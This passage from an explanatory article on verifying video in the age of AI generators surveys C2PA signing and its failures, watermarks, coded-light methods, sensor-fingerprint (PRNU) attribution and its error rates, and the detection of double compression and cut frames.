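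Much of the research on power-grid traces has also taken place under controlled conditions. In June 2026, Chen won $50,000 to move the Binghamton technology out of the laboratory and test it on real-world data. The team has an early version of its detector, CerVaLens, for Google's Pixel 10 phones. Chen presents it as a complement to AI-based detection.

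## The case for marking video when it is made

The third view is that cameras and AI generators should deliberately add evidence for examiners when they make a video. Sensor noise and mains hum are present only by accident, and a platform's compression can weaken both.

The idea is older than convincing AI video. About fifteen years ago the human rights group WITNESS and a partner began building apps for trustworthy recording, because people were dismissing real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that the group wanted an "eyewitness mode" on every camera, but that the large technology companies weren't ready for it.

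The case for marking video has grown stronger as generators have improved. In *Noise-Coded Illumination*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) call it "a losing strategy in the long term" to judge a video only by what natural video looks like, since forgers can train their software on the same footage as everybody else. Examiners need information that forgers lack, and a secret key can provide it. Someone with the key may be able to distinguish marked from unmarked video almost perfectly (a total variation distance close to 1), even when the two look alike to everyone else (a distance near 0). After poor results from their 18 detectors, Liu and colleagues write that passive detection "may have reached its limits" and recommend watermarks alongside detectors trained on compressed video.

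### How a camera signs a recording

The main standard for signing comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Sony, Google, Meta and the Associated Press. The standard defines Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's history whose parts are set out in C2PA (2025).

When a camera saves a video, its software computes the file's hash, which changes if anyone alters a single bit. The software then writes a list of statements, which the standard calls assertions. Every record must include the hash and what the signer did to the file, such as creating or editing it. Many also include the time, place or device.

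The camera signs this list with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to make a new one. A certificate from an approved authority links the key to a product and records how well the product protects the key. An outside service can add a time-stamp, which proves that the file existed by then. Without a time-stamp, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires.

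To check the video, a viewer's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It then verifies the signature, looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's list of trusted authorities, and should also check that nobody has revoked the certificate.

Any edit changes the hash, so an editing program that follows the standard has to write a new record. The program lists the original video as an "ingredient", describes the changes and signs the record with its own key. It also checks the original when the user imports it and stores the result. The new file usually doesn't contain the original video, so a later viewer cannot recompute the original's hash and has to rely on the stored result. An examiner who wants to confirm that result needs the original file.

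A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since somebody signed it and that the signing key had a certificate from a trusted authority, but not that the statements in the record are true. C2PA says that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is accurate. A camera pointed at a screen, for example, will sign its recording of whatever the screen shows. Trust in the signature also depends on trust in the device that holds the key.

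### Cameras that signed fakes

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. In early September a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign an image it had not taken. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he put an image file from elsewhere on the memory card and used the camera's multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The camera signed the result as its own photograph. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the signed picture in one demonstration was an AI image of a pug flying a jet.

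The camera had signed something it should have refused, but its key was genuine and Horshack had not broken the cryptography. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, which also withdrew support from the honest photographs. heise online's *Photo news* reports that some checking sites still accepted the false images afterwards. Revocation works only if the software used to check a file looks for it.

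The problem extends beyond Nikon. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI image that passed as a signed photograph from Google's Pixel phone, and a YouTube video falsely labelled "captured with a camera". A court considering a valid signature should therefore ask which device made it and whether anyone had found a way to misuse that device by the time of the signature.

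In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro mode that tries to close the gap by having the sensor sign the raw pixels before they leave its hardware. A file copied onto the phone would never pass through the sensor, so Horshack's trick should not work. Apple's servers later check the signature, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign it with the same key used for all such pictures, so the signature does not identify the photographer. If a sensor's output drifts too far from what Apple expects, Apple can revoke all the images from that sensor. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes the scheme as separate from C2PA and reports developers' objection that Apple's promise of anonymity depends on its own cloud.

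### How far signing has spread

C2PA keeps a public list of products that have passed its checks, but the length of that list is a poor guide to how many disputed videos will carry a signature. Much of the support is for photographs. Apple's Reference Image is a photo mode that users must switch on. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* charges individual photographers $24.99 a year for signing on its α and FX cameras, and as of December 2026 that service covers only still images. Sony has a separate offer for news organisations. Google's Pixel phones sign through C2PA itself.

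A signed file's credentials also have to survive being uploaded to a platform. In October 2025, journalists generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube labelled the video, with the notice "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, where users had to click to find it. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the big platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

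This was one clip on one occasion, but larger checks also found gaps in labelling. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, uploaded 516 posts with AI images and videos to five platforms and found correct labels on 169, about a third. By March 2026 some platforms could read some marks. IPTC, the body behind the main metadata standard for news photographs, reports that in a study that month Pinterest detected OpenAI's credentials on images but not Google's.

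Platforms lose credentials partly because they re-encode uploads, which changes the file so that the old hash no longer matches. To keep the credentials, the platform would have to write and sign a new record that lists the upload as an ingredient. C2PA's other remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and put an invisible watermark in the video that points to it. This only helps if the watermark survives and software looks for it.

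### Watermarks in a generator's output

A watermark is part of the picture, so it stays when a platform deletes the metadata. In a simple version, the generator's owner uses a secret key to produce a pattern w, with a value of +1 or −1 for each pixel, and adds a faint copy to the frame x:

y = x + a · w

To read the mark, the owner's software multiplies each pixel of y by the matching value of w and averages the results. The picture is unrelated to the pattern, so its contributions almost cancel and the average is close to a. The typical error is σ/√N, where N is the number of pixels and σ measures how much their brightness varies.

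In a frame of one million pixels with σ = 50 grey levels, a watermark of half a level is too faint to see. The error is 0.05 levels, so the watermark is ten times the error. If compression then removes nine tenths of the watermark, what remains is no larger than the error, and a detector can't find it in that frame.

Newer systems use two neural networks, one to add the mark and another to find it. Engineers train them together on cropped and compressed copies so that the mark survives ordinary handling. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, works this way. Cropping and compression can still damage such marks, according to Scientific American.

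Apple is adopting Google's SynthID for pictures that Apple's AI tools have altered, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026). A SynthID mark can therefore appear on a real photograph from which the owner removed a passer-by. The mark shows that an AI tool processed the file, but not that the scene is invented. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine recording could make a trivial AI edit and then present the mark as evidence that the recording is fake.

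A mark also has to be noticed to help people. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested whether chatbots could recognise Sora videos as AI-generated. The Decoder reports that with OpenAI's visible watermark intact, Grok missed 30% of the videos and ChatGPT missed 7.5%, while Gemini recognised them all. Services that remove the visible watermark appeared soon after the Sora app was released.

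A larger weakness is that forgers can choose a generator that doesn't mark its videos. The Washington Post found that Sora's version for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials. Forgers can also use open-weight models such as Wan-2.2, Hunyuan-1.5 and LTX-2, which are free to download and which Liu and colleagues used to make fakes for their tests. If the program adds a watermark as a separate step, the user can delete that step. A developer can instead train the model to put the mark in every output, but a user who has the weights can retrain it to leave the mark out.

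Suppose a platform receives 1,000 real videos and 1,000 fakes, and half the fakes carry a watermark it can read. The platform can label those 500 fakes without mislabeling any real videos, which none of Liu and colleagues' detectors came close to doing. A third of the 1,500 unmarked videos would still be fake. Labeling half the fakes would be very useful to a platform full of casual AI clips. In a lawsuit, however, a forger has a strong reason to avoid a generator that adds watermarks, so a judge could infer almost nothing from the absence of one.

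### A secret code in the light

The organiser of a press conference controls the lamps, but not the audience's phones or any generator later used on the footage. Michael and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, make a lamp's brightness fluctuate very slightly in a secret, random-looking pattern. Every camera in the room records this pattern without the camera's owner doing anything.

For one pixel of a still scene, the recorded brightness at time t is

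y(t) = (l + c(t)) · r + n(t)

Here l is the lamp's steady brightness, c(t) is the secret code, r is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera from that spot, and n(t) is noise. An analyst who knows the code multiplies the spot's brightness in each frame by the code's value at that moment, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared code values. The steady light and the noise nearly cancel, which leaves r. Repeating this for every pixel produces what Michael and colleagues call a code image, which shows the scene as if the coded lamp were its only light.

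The code can be very faint. Suppose it changes a pixel by half a grey level while noise changes the pixel by three. Nobody could see the code in a single frame. Averaging over 450 frames, the window that Michael and colleagues used for most experiments, reduces the noise to about 0.14 levels, and the code is then more than three times as large as the noise.

If a forger pastes a sign onto the back wall, the sign's pixels do not follow the code, so the sign looks black in the code image. It also lacks the shadow that the coded lamp would have cast. Each moment has its own stretch of code, so the analyst can work out when the camera recorded each part of the video. Cutting out a spoken sentence leaves a jump in these times, and slowing the footage makes the code run at the wrong rate.

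The code fluctuates between 2 and 9 times a second, which is slow enough for a camera at 24 frames a second to capture and fast enough that the camera's automatic exposure is unlikely to correct for it. Two lamps can carry different codes, which gives the analyst two code images. A forger who learned the codes would have to make a false object look correctly lit by each lamp separately.

Michael and colleagues tried the method in nine real scenes, using computer screens and a modified LED lamp that costs less than $50. At one public event, an audience of more than 100 people did not notice the coded light. In a staged television interview, they replaced an answer with remarks from an earlier sound check to make the guest seem to support fake political videos. The code showed that the camera had recorded the answers before the questions. The method also worked on videos that popular hosting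 sites had compressed. As compression became extreme, detection of pasted objects became unreliable before detection of cuts did.

Outdoors, sunlight overwhelmed the code when the analysts averaged the whole frame, so they had to search for shaded patches where it was stronger. Constant movement also blurs the code image, and objects that reflect little of the coded light look black in it whether or not they are real. Edits that only change how light or dark a surface is, by multiplying its pixel values, are especially hard to find because the code in those pixels scales with them and still looks right.

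The evidence is promising, but it comes from the inventors. Their measurements mostly concern how strongly the code stands out from the noise, and a court would also want to know how often the method wrongly flags a genuine recording. Michael and colleagues also leave open who should have access to the code. If only a politician's staff hold it, they alone can say whether embarrassing footage is genuine. Publishing it would let anyone check the footage, but forgers could use the code too.

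### What the law now requires

In the European Union, companies that provide AI generators must now mark the output in a form that software can read. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, reported that this duty, in Article 50(2) of the AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026 even though the EU had delayed its rules for high-risk systems. Generators launched after that date had to mark their output from the first day, but Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

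Ball objects that a company can obey this rule with a mark that only software can detect, so a person who receives the video in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The duty also falls on the provider and does not physically prevent someone from removing the mark from a downloaded model.

A California law signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in October 2025 will also require large platforms to show users any information in a file that could reveal AI generation or alteration, according to The Washington Post. The newspaper gave the start as 2026, but the law as signed, AB 853, sets 1 January 2027. AB 853 also postponed an earlier act, which requires the largest generator companies to mark their output, from January to 2 August 2026. Unless legislators have moved the dates again, the generator companies' duty applies now and the platforms' duty begins in a few weeks.

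### Which recordings need a mark

Supporters of marking can answer much of this by pointing out that most footage is never disputed, so not every video needs a mark. Michael and colleagues propose coded light for public events and interviews, where manipulation is likely and one lamp can protect everyone's recordings. C2PA gives the example of a human rights worker who films police violence with a signing camera. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, describes a wider change in how people think about C2PA, from a way to expose fakes to a way to prove that footage is real. For that purpose, forgers avoiding marks matters less, provided honest people use them.

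The reply is convincing for a press conference or a police body camera. It is weaker for unexpected events, such as a fight in a car park that a passer-by films on an old phone. It also does little for the victim of a wholly invented scene. Coded lamps in a lecture hall can expose a doctored video of the lecture, but they can't expose a fake of the same speaker taking a bribe in a hotel room, because nobody would expect to find a code there.

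Older recordings have no marks either, and courts will go on hearing cases about them for years. Examiners of this footage still depend on the traces that recording left by accident. Asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA says "Maybe", and it warns against treating all such media as less trustworthy. The owner of an archive could sign and time-stamp its old videos today, which would prove that the files existed before any generator released later, though not that a camera recorded them.

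## Can a camera's own traces show that a camera made the video?

A phone recording with no added watermark still contains something similar to one, the sensor fingerprint (PRNU). Anyone who has the phone can measure this pattern and look for it in a disputed video. No example better supports the view that physical traces will keep their value. But modern phones alter each frame heavily before saving it, which makes this method harder to use.

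### How a sensor leaves a fingerprint

Researchers describe the brightness of each pixel with a simple model, which *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) restates:

I = I₀(1 + K) + Θ

Here I is the brightness the camera records, I₀ is the brightness a perfect sensor would record, K is the pixel's fixed error and Θ is all other noise. A pixel with K = 0.01 reads 1% too high in every picture. This adds two levels in a bright area with a level of 200 but nothing in a completely black area, so dark footage makes poor evidence.

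To separate the fingerprint from the scene, the examiner's software applies a denoising filter F, which smooths away the grain, and subtracts the result from the original:

W = I − F(I)

The noise residual W contains the fingerprint, but also random noise and any fine detail, such as hair or grass, that the filter removed along with the grain.

One picture is not enough to measure the fingerprint. If random noise changes a pixel by five levels, it hides an excess of two. The software therefore combines many pictures from the same camera, pixel by pixel:

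K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²

The estimate K̂ is the value of K that best fits all the residuals. Bright pictures get more weight because the fingerprint is stronger in them. With 100 pictures, the random noise falls to about half a level, so the two-level excess stands out.

To test a questioned frame, the software multiplies K̂ by the frame's brightness, which gives the pattern that the phone should have left, and correlates it with the frame's own residual. It then slides the pattern to every other position and repeats the calculation. If the phone recorded the frame, the correlation should jump where the pixels line up and stay near zero everywhere else. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) measures the jump:

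PCE = (correlation at the peak)² / average of (correlation elsewhere)²

Researchers usually treat a PCE above 60 as a match, which means the peak is at least 7.7 times the typical correlation elsewhere. If those other correlations were random and followed a bell curve, a 1080-line frame, with its two million positions, would reach 60 by chance about once in 50 million comparisons. In practice, false matches are far more common, mostly because different cameras share some patterns.

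### Testing a seized phone

Suppose police have seized a phone and want to know whether it recorded a 20-second video of an assault. The examiner first notes the video's resolution and works out which lens the phone would have used, since each lens has its own sensor. If the phone can record without electronic stabilisation, the examiner uses it to film reference clips in the same mode as the questioned video, pointing it at something bright and featureless, such as an overcast sky.

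Many phones, however, stabilise all their video. In *PRNU-Based Video Source Attribution*, Ferrara, Iuliani and Piva (2022) therefore take the fingerprint from still photographs, which stabilisation does not affect. The software then has to shrink and crop this fingerprint to fit the video. In one example from *Video capturing device identification through block-based PRNU matching* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the fingerprint and video lined up at a scale of 0.531, with an offset of about 520 pixels in one direction and 256 in the other.

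Next, the software calculates the residual and the PCE for each frame of the questioned video and keeps the highest PCE. A PCE of 300 would support the claim that this phone recorded the video. If the PCE is 25, the examiner should normally call the result inconclusive, because the phone's processing may have destroyed the fingerprint.

Two controls help the examiner interpret either score. Known videos from the seized phone, put through the same compression, show what score to expect from a true match. Fingerprints from several other phones of the same model show how high a false match can score.

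### How often the test is right

The fingerprint's reputation comes from its use on still photographs. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) tested the method on more than a million Flickr images from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* reports that, at a threshold of 60, the method detected the right camera 97.6% of the time, with about one false match in 100,000. By 2011, a US federal court in Alabama had a case involving such evidence.

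The rates are lower for phone video. Forensic Focus' *How To Investigate The Source Camera Of Digital Videos* reports that Authenticate, Amped Software's examination program, matched 80% of videos to the right device and wrongly matched 0.2% with the same threshold. These are the vendor's own results, on unshared files from a phone video collection published in 2017.

At those rates, a match is 400 times as likely if the phone recorded the video as if another phone did (0.80 divided by 0.002). Forensic scientists call this number a likelihood ratio. A failure to match is only about five times as likely if another phone recorded the video (0.998 divided by 0.20). The test is therefore much better at confirming a source than at excluding one, and the difference grows as the footage gets worse.

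### Why video is harder

A codec saves space by discarding faint, irregular detail, which is what the fingerprint consists of. *PRNU Estimation from Encoded Videos Using Block-Based Weighting* (2020) grouped 517 videos by how many bits the codec had spent on each pixel. The conventional method found the fingerprint in only 2 of the 103 most compressed videos, those below 0.024 bits per pixel, and in 92 of the 104 least compressed, those above 0.172. For 1080-line video at 30 frames a second, those limits correspond to about 1.5 and 10.7 megabits a second. The best of the paper's alternative methods weighted parts of the frame by how well the codec had preserved them. It found the fingerprint in 307 videos overall, up from 226, but in only 10 of the most compressed group.

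Shrinking the picture also damages the fingerprint. Altinisik and Sencar (2019), in *Source Camera Verification for Strongly Stabilized Videos*, cite earlier work in which reducing the sensor's output by a factor of more than six removed almost all of the fingerprint, even from high-quality video, when the examiner did not know how the camera had reduced it.

Electronic stabilisation causes a different problem because it moves the fingerprint, though it doesn't necessarily destroy it. To steady a shaky clip, the phone shifts and warps each frame by a different amount. A shift of one pixel puts each pixel's error in its neighbour's place, so averaging the frames cancels out the fingerprint. On an iPhone 4s, Ferrara and colleagues found that the fingerprint's position varied between frames with a standard deviation of about 6 pixels horizontally and 10 vertically. *Facing Device Attribution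 Problem for Stabilized Video Sequences* (2018) warned that the method might be of little use on modern phone video unless examiners corrected for stabilisation.

To make the correction, the software tries many shifts, scales and sometimes rotations for each frame and keeps whichever gives the highest PCE. Altinisik and Sencar report that earlier methods of this kind matched between 71% and 91% of videos from phones with stabilisation, at a false positive rate of 1%. Another method reached 87% accuracy on a set of videos downloaded from YouTube, so an upload does not always erase the fingerprint. But each extra alignment the software tries adds another chance of an accidental peak, so examiners can't keep searching until something matches.

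Those methods assume that the phone shifted each frame as a whole. Many phones also correct for the rolling shutter by bending some rows more than others, so no single shift lines up the whole frame. Altinisik and Sencar therefore matched blocks of 500 by 500 pixels separately. Of 81 videos that the older methods couldn't handle, they matched 19 using five frames from each, or 24 using ten. The full search took about 35 minutes per frame. None of 189 videos from other devices produced a false match, although a sample of that size can't rule out a false-match rate of up to about 1.6%.

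Li and colleagues also match the fingerprint in small blocks but skip the search for rotation, which saves time, and they report better results than earlier methods on a public set of videos. Some phones leave the first frame of a clip unstabilised, which can give the examiner one good frame. But genuine recordings with strong stabilisation failed to match in at least 70% of Altinisik and Sencar's tests, so a missing fingerprint in such footage has almost no value as evidence in court.

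### False matches between phones of the same model

Compression and stabilisation mainly cause missed matches. Computational photography, in which a phone's software merges exposures and reworks the picture, has also caused false matches. In *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020) collected over 33,000 Flickr photographs from 45 phone models and 25 camera models. They compared each device's fingerprint with photographs from other devices of the same model, using the usual threshold of 60. The iPhone 11 Pro gave false matches 8.5% of the time, the Samsung Galaxy S10 18.1%, and the Huawei P20 Pro 28.6%, though the sample included only two P20 Pros.

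Location tags showed that the photographs came from places far apart, so shared ownership was an unlikely explanation. Most of the iPhone errors involved Portrait mode, which blurs the background with software. Iuliani and colleagues could not find the cause of the errors on other brands. Huawei's Mate 20 Pro gave 27.4% false matches at 20 megapixels and none at 40, and many models had almost no errors, so a single error rate for all phones would be misleading.

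At a false match rate of 28.6%, even a test that never missed a genuine recording would have a likelihood ratio of only 3.5, compared with 400 in the vendor's video test. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because false matches often scored higher than typical true ones.

Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, asked whether newer phones still leave an individual fingerprint. They took 1,200 photographs from 30 recent phones and compared only phones with the same model and software version, which is the hardest case. The estimated fingerprints contained a component shared by all phones in a group, which raised the match scores of the wrong phones. Keeping false matches to 5% required raising the match threshold from 60 to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the group.

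To correct for this, they subtract the shared part from the score. If a photograph scores 900 against the suspect's phone but averages 850 against others of the same model, its new score is only 50. A photograph that scores 300 against the suspect's phone and averages 20 against the others gets a new score of 280, which makes it a much better match.

| Phone | True matches, usual score | True matches, new score |
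|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL | 51–53% | 60–78% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra | 30–52% | 44–70% |
| Apple iPhone 17 Pro Max | 11–33% | 78–94% |

All the figures are for a false positive rate of 5%, and the ranges cover different models or software versions. They show that an individual fingerprint survives in these phones' photographs, especially on the iPhone, where the usual score barely detected it. Examiners cannot yet use this as a test in casework. Loison and colleagues consider a 5% error rate too high for that, and they had at most six phones in any group. They also worked with photographs, whereas video from the same phones is compressed more and usually stabilised.

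The new score is also hard to use on a suspected AI video because the method assumes that one of the phones being compared recorded it. Anyone who claims that no camera recorded the video is disputing that assumption.

### What the fingerprint can show about AI

A fully generated video should match a given phone's fingerprint only by accident, but a missing fingerprint does not show that the video was generated. Another phone may have recorded it, or the right phone may have compressed and warped it too much for the fingerprint to be detected. Examiners who treat a missing fingerprint as proof of a deepfake will wrongly label a lot of genuine footage as fake.

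The false matches between phones matter most when the dispute is about whose phone made a recording. If the question is whether a phone or a generator made it, a pattern that identifies only the phone model is still some evidence for a phone, since it suggests that the manufacturer's software processed the picture. This evidence may weaken, because many pictures online contain the shared pattern, and a generator could learn it far more easily than the fingerprint of one person's phone.

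Few studies have directly tested the fingerprint on current video generators, and the closest recent evidence comes from still images and older kinds of deepfake. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) examined AI inpainting, which replaces a selected part of a real photograph. The software passes the entire picture through an encoder and decoder, which destroyed the fingerprint everywhere, even in areas that looked unchanged. Most video generators also build their frames with a decoder, so they probably destroy the fingerprint of any real footage they start from.

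The researchers also added artificial noise with the same statistics as real sensor noise, but this did not restore the fingerprint. The result supports the argument that realistic grain is much easier to produce than the grain of one particular camera.

However, when the researchers copied the original pixels back around the altered area, the fingerprint returned exactly in those pixels. A video partly altered this way could match the phone with a high score while showing something that never happened. The examiner then has to check the fingerprint region by region for a gap where the new material sits. Shadows, overexposed areas and heavily compressed patches can also lack the fingerprint, so a gap doesn't prove forgery. In a stabilised video, the signal may be too weak for such a detailed map.

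Videos generated from a real photograph are another difficult case. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) compared a deepfake video made from a laptop camera's picture with that camera's fingerprint. The deepfake scored 45, an ordinary picture from the camera scored 102, and a deepfake made from another camera's picture scored almost zero. The paper counts the 45 as a successful rejection because its threshold was 50. But a score of 45 would almost never occur by chance, so part of the source picture's fingerprint probably survived in the fake. This is one small test, and a newer generator may preserve less. Still, the result is a reason to ask whether a video that matches a phone's fingerprint could have been generated from a photograph taken with that phone.

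### Timing and movement

A rolling shutter leaves traces of its own, because the sensor pauses between the last row of one frame and the first row of the next. At 30 frames a second, each cycle lasts 33 milliseconds, so a pause that takes up 15% of the cycle lasts about 5 milliseconds. In *Analysis of Rolling Shutter Effect on ENF based Video Forensics*, Vatansever, Dirik and Memon (2019) show how to estimate this pause from the flicker of mains lighting and propose using it to help verify a camera.

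Fast movement can also reveal how long a camera takes to read the rows of its sensor. If the camera pans so that the scene moves at 1,000 pixels a second, and reading all the rows takes 20 milliseconds, an upright post will lean by 20 pixels from top to bottom. Generated footage may contain leaning posts too, because the training videos did, but it is less likely to show the timing of one phone's recording mode consistently from start to finish. Phones of the same model usually share their timing, so this test can't identify an individual device. Rolling-shutter correction may also remove the lean.

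Phones use motion sensors to guide stabilisation, Altinisik and Sencar note. If a log of the readings exists, it allows a more independent comparison, because an examiner can check whether the picture moved when the phone did. With a lens that covers 65 degrees across a frame 1,920 pixels wide, turning the phone by one degree should shift a distant scene by about 26 pixels. A hand tremor recorded in the log should also appear in the picture at the same moment, allowing for any movement that stabilisation removed.

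This check is most useful when the recording app saved the log and signed it together with the video. Phones often use the readings without saving them in a form that an examiner can retrieve. An unsigned log that turns up later is weak evidence, because software could calculate a matching log from the movement in a fake video.

### When a forger copies the fingerprint

A forger can estimate a phone's fingerprint from photographs that its owner has posted and add it to an image that the phone never took. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen recognised in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* that this could frame an innocent person, and they developed ways to expose the forgery.

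Their defence, the triangle test, uses an imperfection in the forger's copy of the fingerprint. A fingerprint estimated from ten photographs also contains small traces of the other noise in those photographs, and the forger adds these traces to the forged image along with the fingerprint. A genuine new picture from the phone shares only the fingerprint with the ten photographs, so the forged image resembles them slightly more than a genuine one would. An examiner who has the photographs that the forger used can check for this extra resemblance.

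In November 2026, Geradts, the Dutch examiner who led the Interpol review of video analysis, tested the triangle test again in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2026). Geradts simulated 100 forgeries, each with a copied fingerprint that reached the usual PCE threshold of 60 without visibly changing the picture. An examiner who looked only at the PCE would have attributed all 100 to the wrong camera. The triangle test detected all 100 at a false positive rate of 5%, and 99 at a rate of 1%.

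The result shows that the defence can work, but not how well it would work in a real case, because the sensors were simulated and the images measured only 128 by 128 pixels. Some genuine images scored surprisingly high, and a conventional fixed cut-off would have misclassified 13% of genuine images as forgeries. Geradts therefore recommends setting the cut-off from a group of unrelated images each time, and warns that the simulation's thresholds do not apply to casework. Newer attacks use neural networks to transfer camera traces and may leave fewer of the remnants that the test needs. Compression would probably also weaken those remnants and make the test harder to apply to video.

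The risk of a copied fingerprint is also a reason to examine the phone and not just the video. Adding a fingerprint to a video does not put an original recording on the phone, and the added fingerprint has to be consistent with how the phone scales and stabilises video. A match is most convincing when the file is still on the phone and the owner had posted few photographs, and least convincing when an anonymous account posts the video and the supposed owner has years of full-quality pictures online.

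### When a forger films a screen

A forger who has the right phone doesn't need to copy its fingerprint, because using the phone to film a generated video on a screen gives the recording a genuine one. The triangle test then has no forged fingerprint to detect, and the examiner has to work out what the phone was filming.

Filming a screen can leave other signs besides the shimmer in Béchard's invented case. The screen's pixel grid may interfere with the sensor's grid and produce ripples, and fresh sensor grain may lie over detail that earlier compression had blurred. These signs are faint, and a platform's re-encoding can remove them.

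Geometric evidence survives compression better. When somebody walks through a real room with a phone, nearby furniture shifts across the picture faster than the far wall. If the phone moves in front of a screen, everything on the screen shifts together because the screen is flat. A forger filming a generated video from a screen can avoid this by fixing the phone in place, so that all the movement comes from the video. But a motion log would then show that the phone was still while the picture moved around the room. A fake that imitates a tripod shot would pass both checks, since its viewpoint doesn't move.

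Evidence that a video was filmed from a screen doesn't establish whether the footage is genuine either, because people also film screens for honest reasons. A shop worker who can't export footage from a security system may film the monitor with a phone before the system overwrites the recording. The fingerprint then confirms which phone made the copy, but the examiner still has to find out where the footage on the monitor came from.

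## Do compression traces and file structure show where a video came from?

A sensor fingerprint can link a video to a phone, but someone may have since cut it, slowed it down or changed its date. Editing software usually compresses the frames again or rewrites the file structure that holds them. Examiners can look for signs of either change without knowing which generator, if any, produced the footage.

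### How a codec stores a frame

A codec such as H.264 divides each frame into small blocks and converts the pixels of each block into frequency coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern, from the block's average brightness to fine stripes. The codec divides the coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number, which forensic researchers call the bin. A player multiplies the bin by the step size to approximate the original coefficient.

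With a step of 6, for example, a coefficient of 37 goes into bin 6, because 37 divided by 6 is about 6.2. The player turns it back into 36. A larger step makes the file smaller but loses more detail, and many of the fine-stripe coefficients become zero.

Codecs save even more space by predicting frames from one another. An I-frame is complete in itself, like a still photograph. For a P-frame, the encoder looks in an earlier frame for the best match to each block and stores the offset, called a motion vector, together with the prediction error, which is whatever the copied block got wrong. A B-frame can also draw on a later frame. The frames from one I-frame to the next form a group of pictures. For each block, the encoder picks the option that minimises

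J = D + λR

where D is the loss of quality, R is the number of bits and λ sets how much quality the encoder will give up to save a bit. Encoders differ in their settings and in how thoroughly they search, so two programs given the same frames usually produce different files.

### Compressing a video twice

Suppose a phone compresses a video with a step of 10, and an editing program then saves it with a step of 6. The phone rounds the coefficient of 37 to 40. The program divides 40 by 6, which gives about 6.7, and rounds it to bin 7, so the player returns 42. If the program had compressed the original frames directly, the player would have returned 36.

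One coefficient reveals nothing, since the examiner never sees the original 37. But after the first compression every coefficient is a multiple of 10, and those multiples can reach only some of the new bins:

| Value after step 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin with step 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Value after step 6 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 48 | 60 |

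Bins 1, 4, 6 and 9 stay empty, and the same gaps repeat every ten bins. A 1080-line frame has about 32,000 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, each with its own coefficient for every pattern, so an examiner who plots how often each bin occurs can see the gaps clearly. The gaps are slightly less clean in real files because the player also rounds the pixels to whole brightness levels. The test works best on I-frames, since in other frames the codec rounds the prediction error rather than the picture.

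Wang and Farid (2006) introduced this kind of test for video in *Exposing digital forgeries in video by detecting double MPEG compression*. eForensics Magazine's *Passive–Blind Forgery Detection Techniques* reproduces their plots, in which the twice-compressed frame shows regular peaks and empty bins.

The trace is fainter when the second compression is stronger, as it often is when a platform recompresses a video. If the first step is 6 and the second is 10, no bin stays empty. Bin 1 receives the coefficients that the first compression rounded to 6 or 12, and bin 2 receives those rounded to 18 or 24, but bin 3 receives only those rounded to 30. Every third bin therefore holds about half as many coefficients as its neighbours. If both compressions use the same step and the blocks line up, the second leaves almost no trace of this kind.

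Double compression is also common in files that nobody has tampered with, so finding it matters mainly when somebody claims that a file is an untouched original, because it contradicts that claim. It does not show what, if anything, changed in the picture between the two compressions.

### Cutting frames out

Deleting frames can leave a separate trace across the sequence of frames, which Wang and Farid's paper also covers. Suppose a phone starts a new group every 12 frames, at frames 0, 12, 24 and so on. Somebody deletes frames 15 to 19 and saves the video with a program that also uses groups of 12. The old frames 24, 36 and 48 are now frames 19, 31 and 43.

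Frames from the same old group share many rounding errors, because the phone built them from the same I-frame. Those errors suddenly change at frame 19, and the new encoder cannot predict the change from frame 18, so the prediction error jumps. It jumps again every 12 frames, at frames 31, 43 and so on. Before the cut, the old and new groups start at the same frames, so there are no such jumps. An examiner can therefore estimate where the cut is from where the jumps begin.

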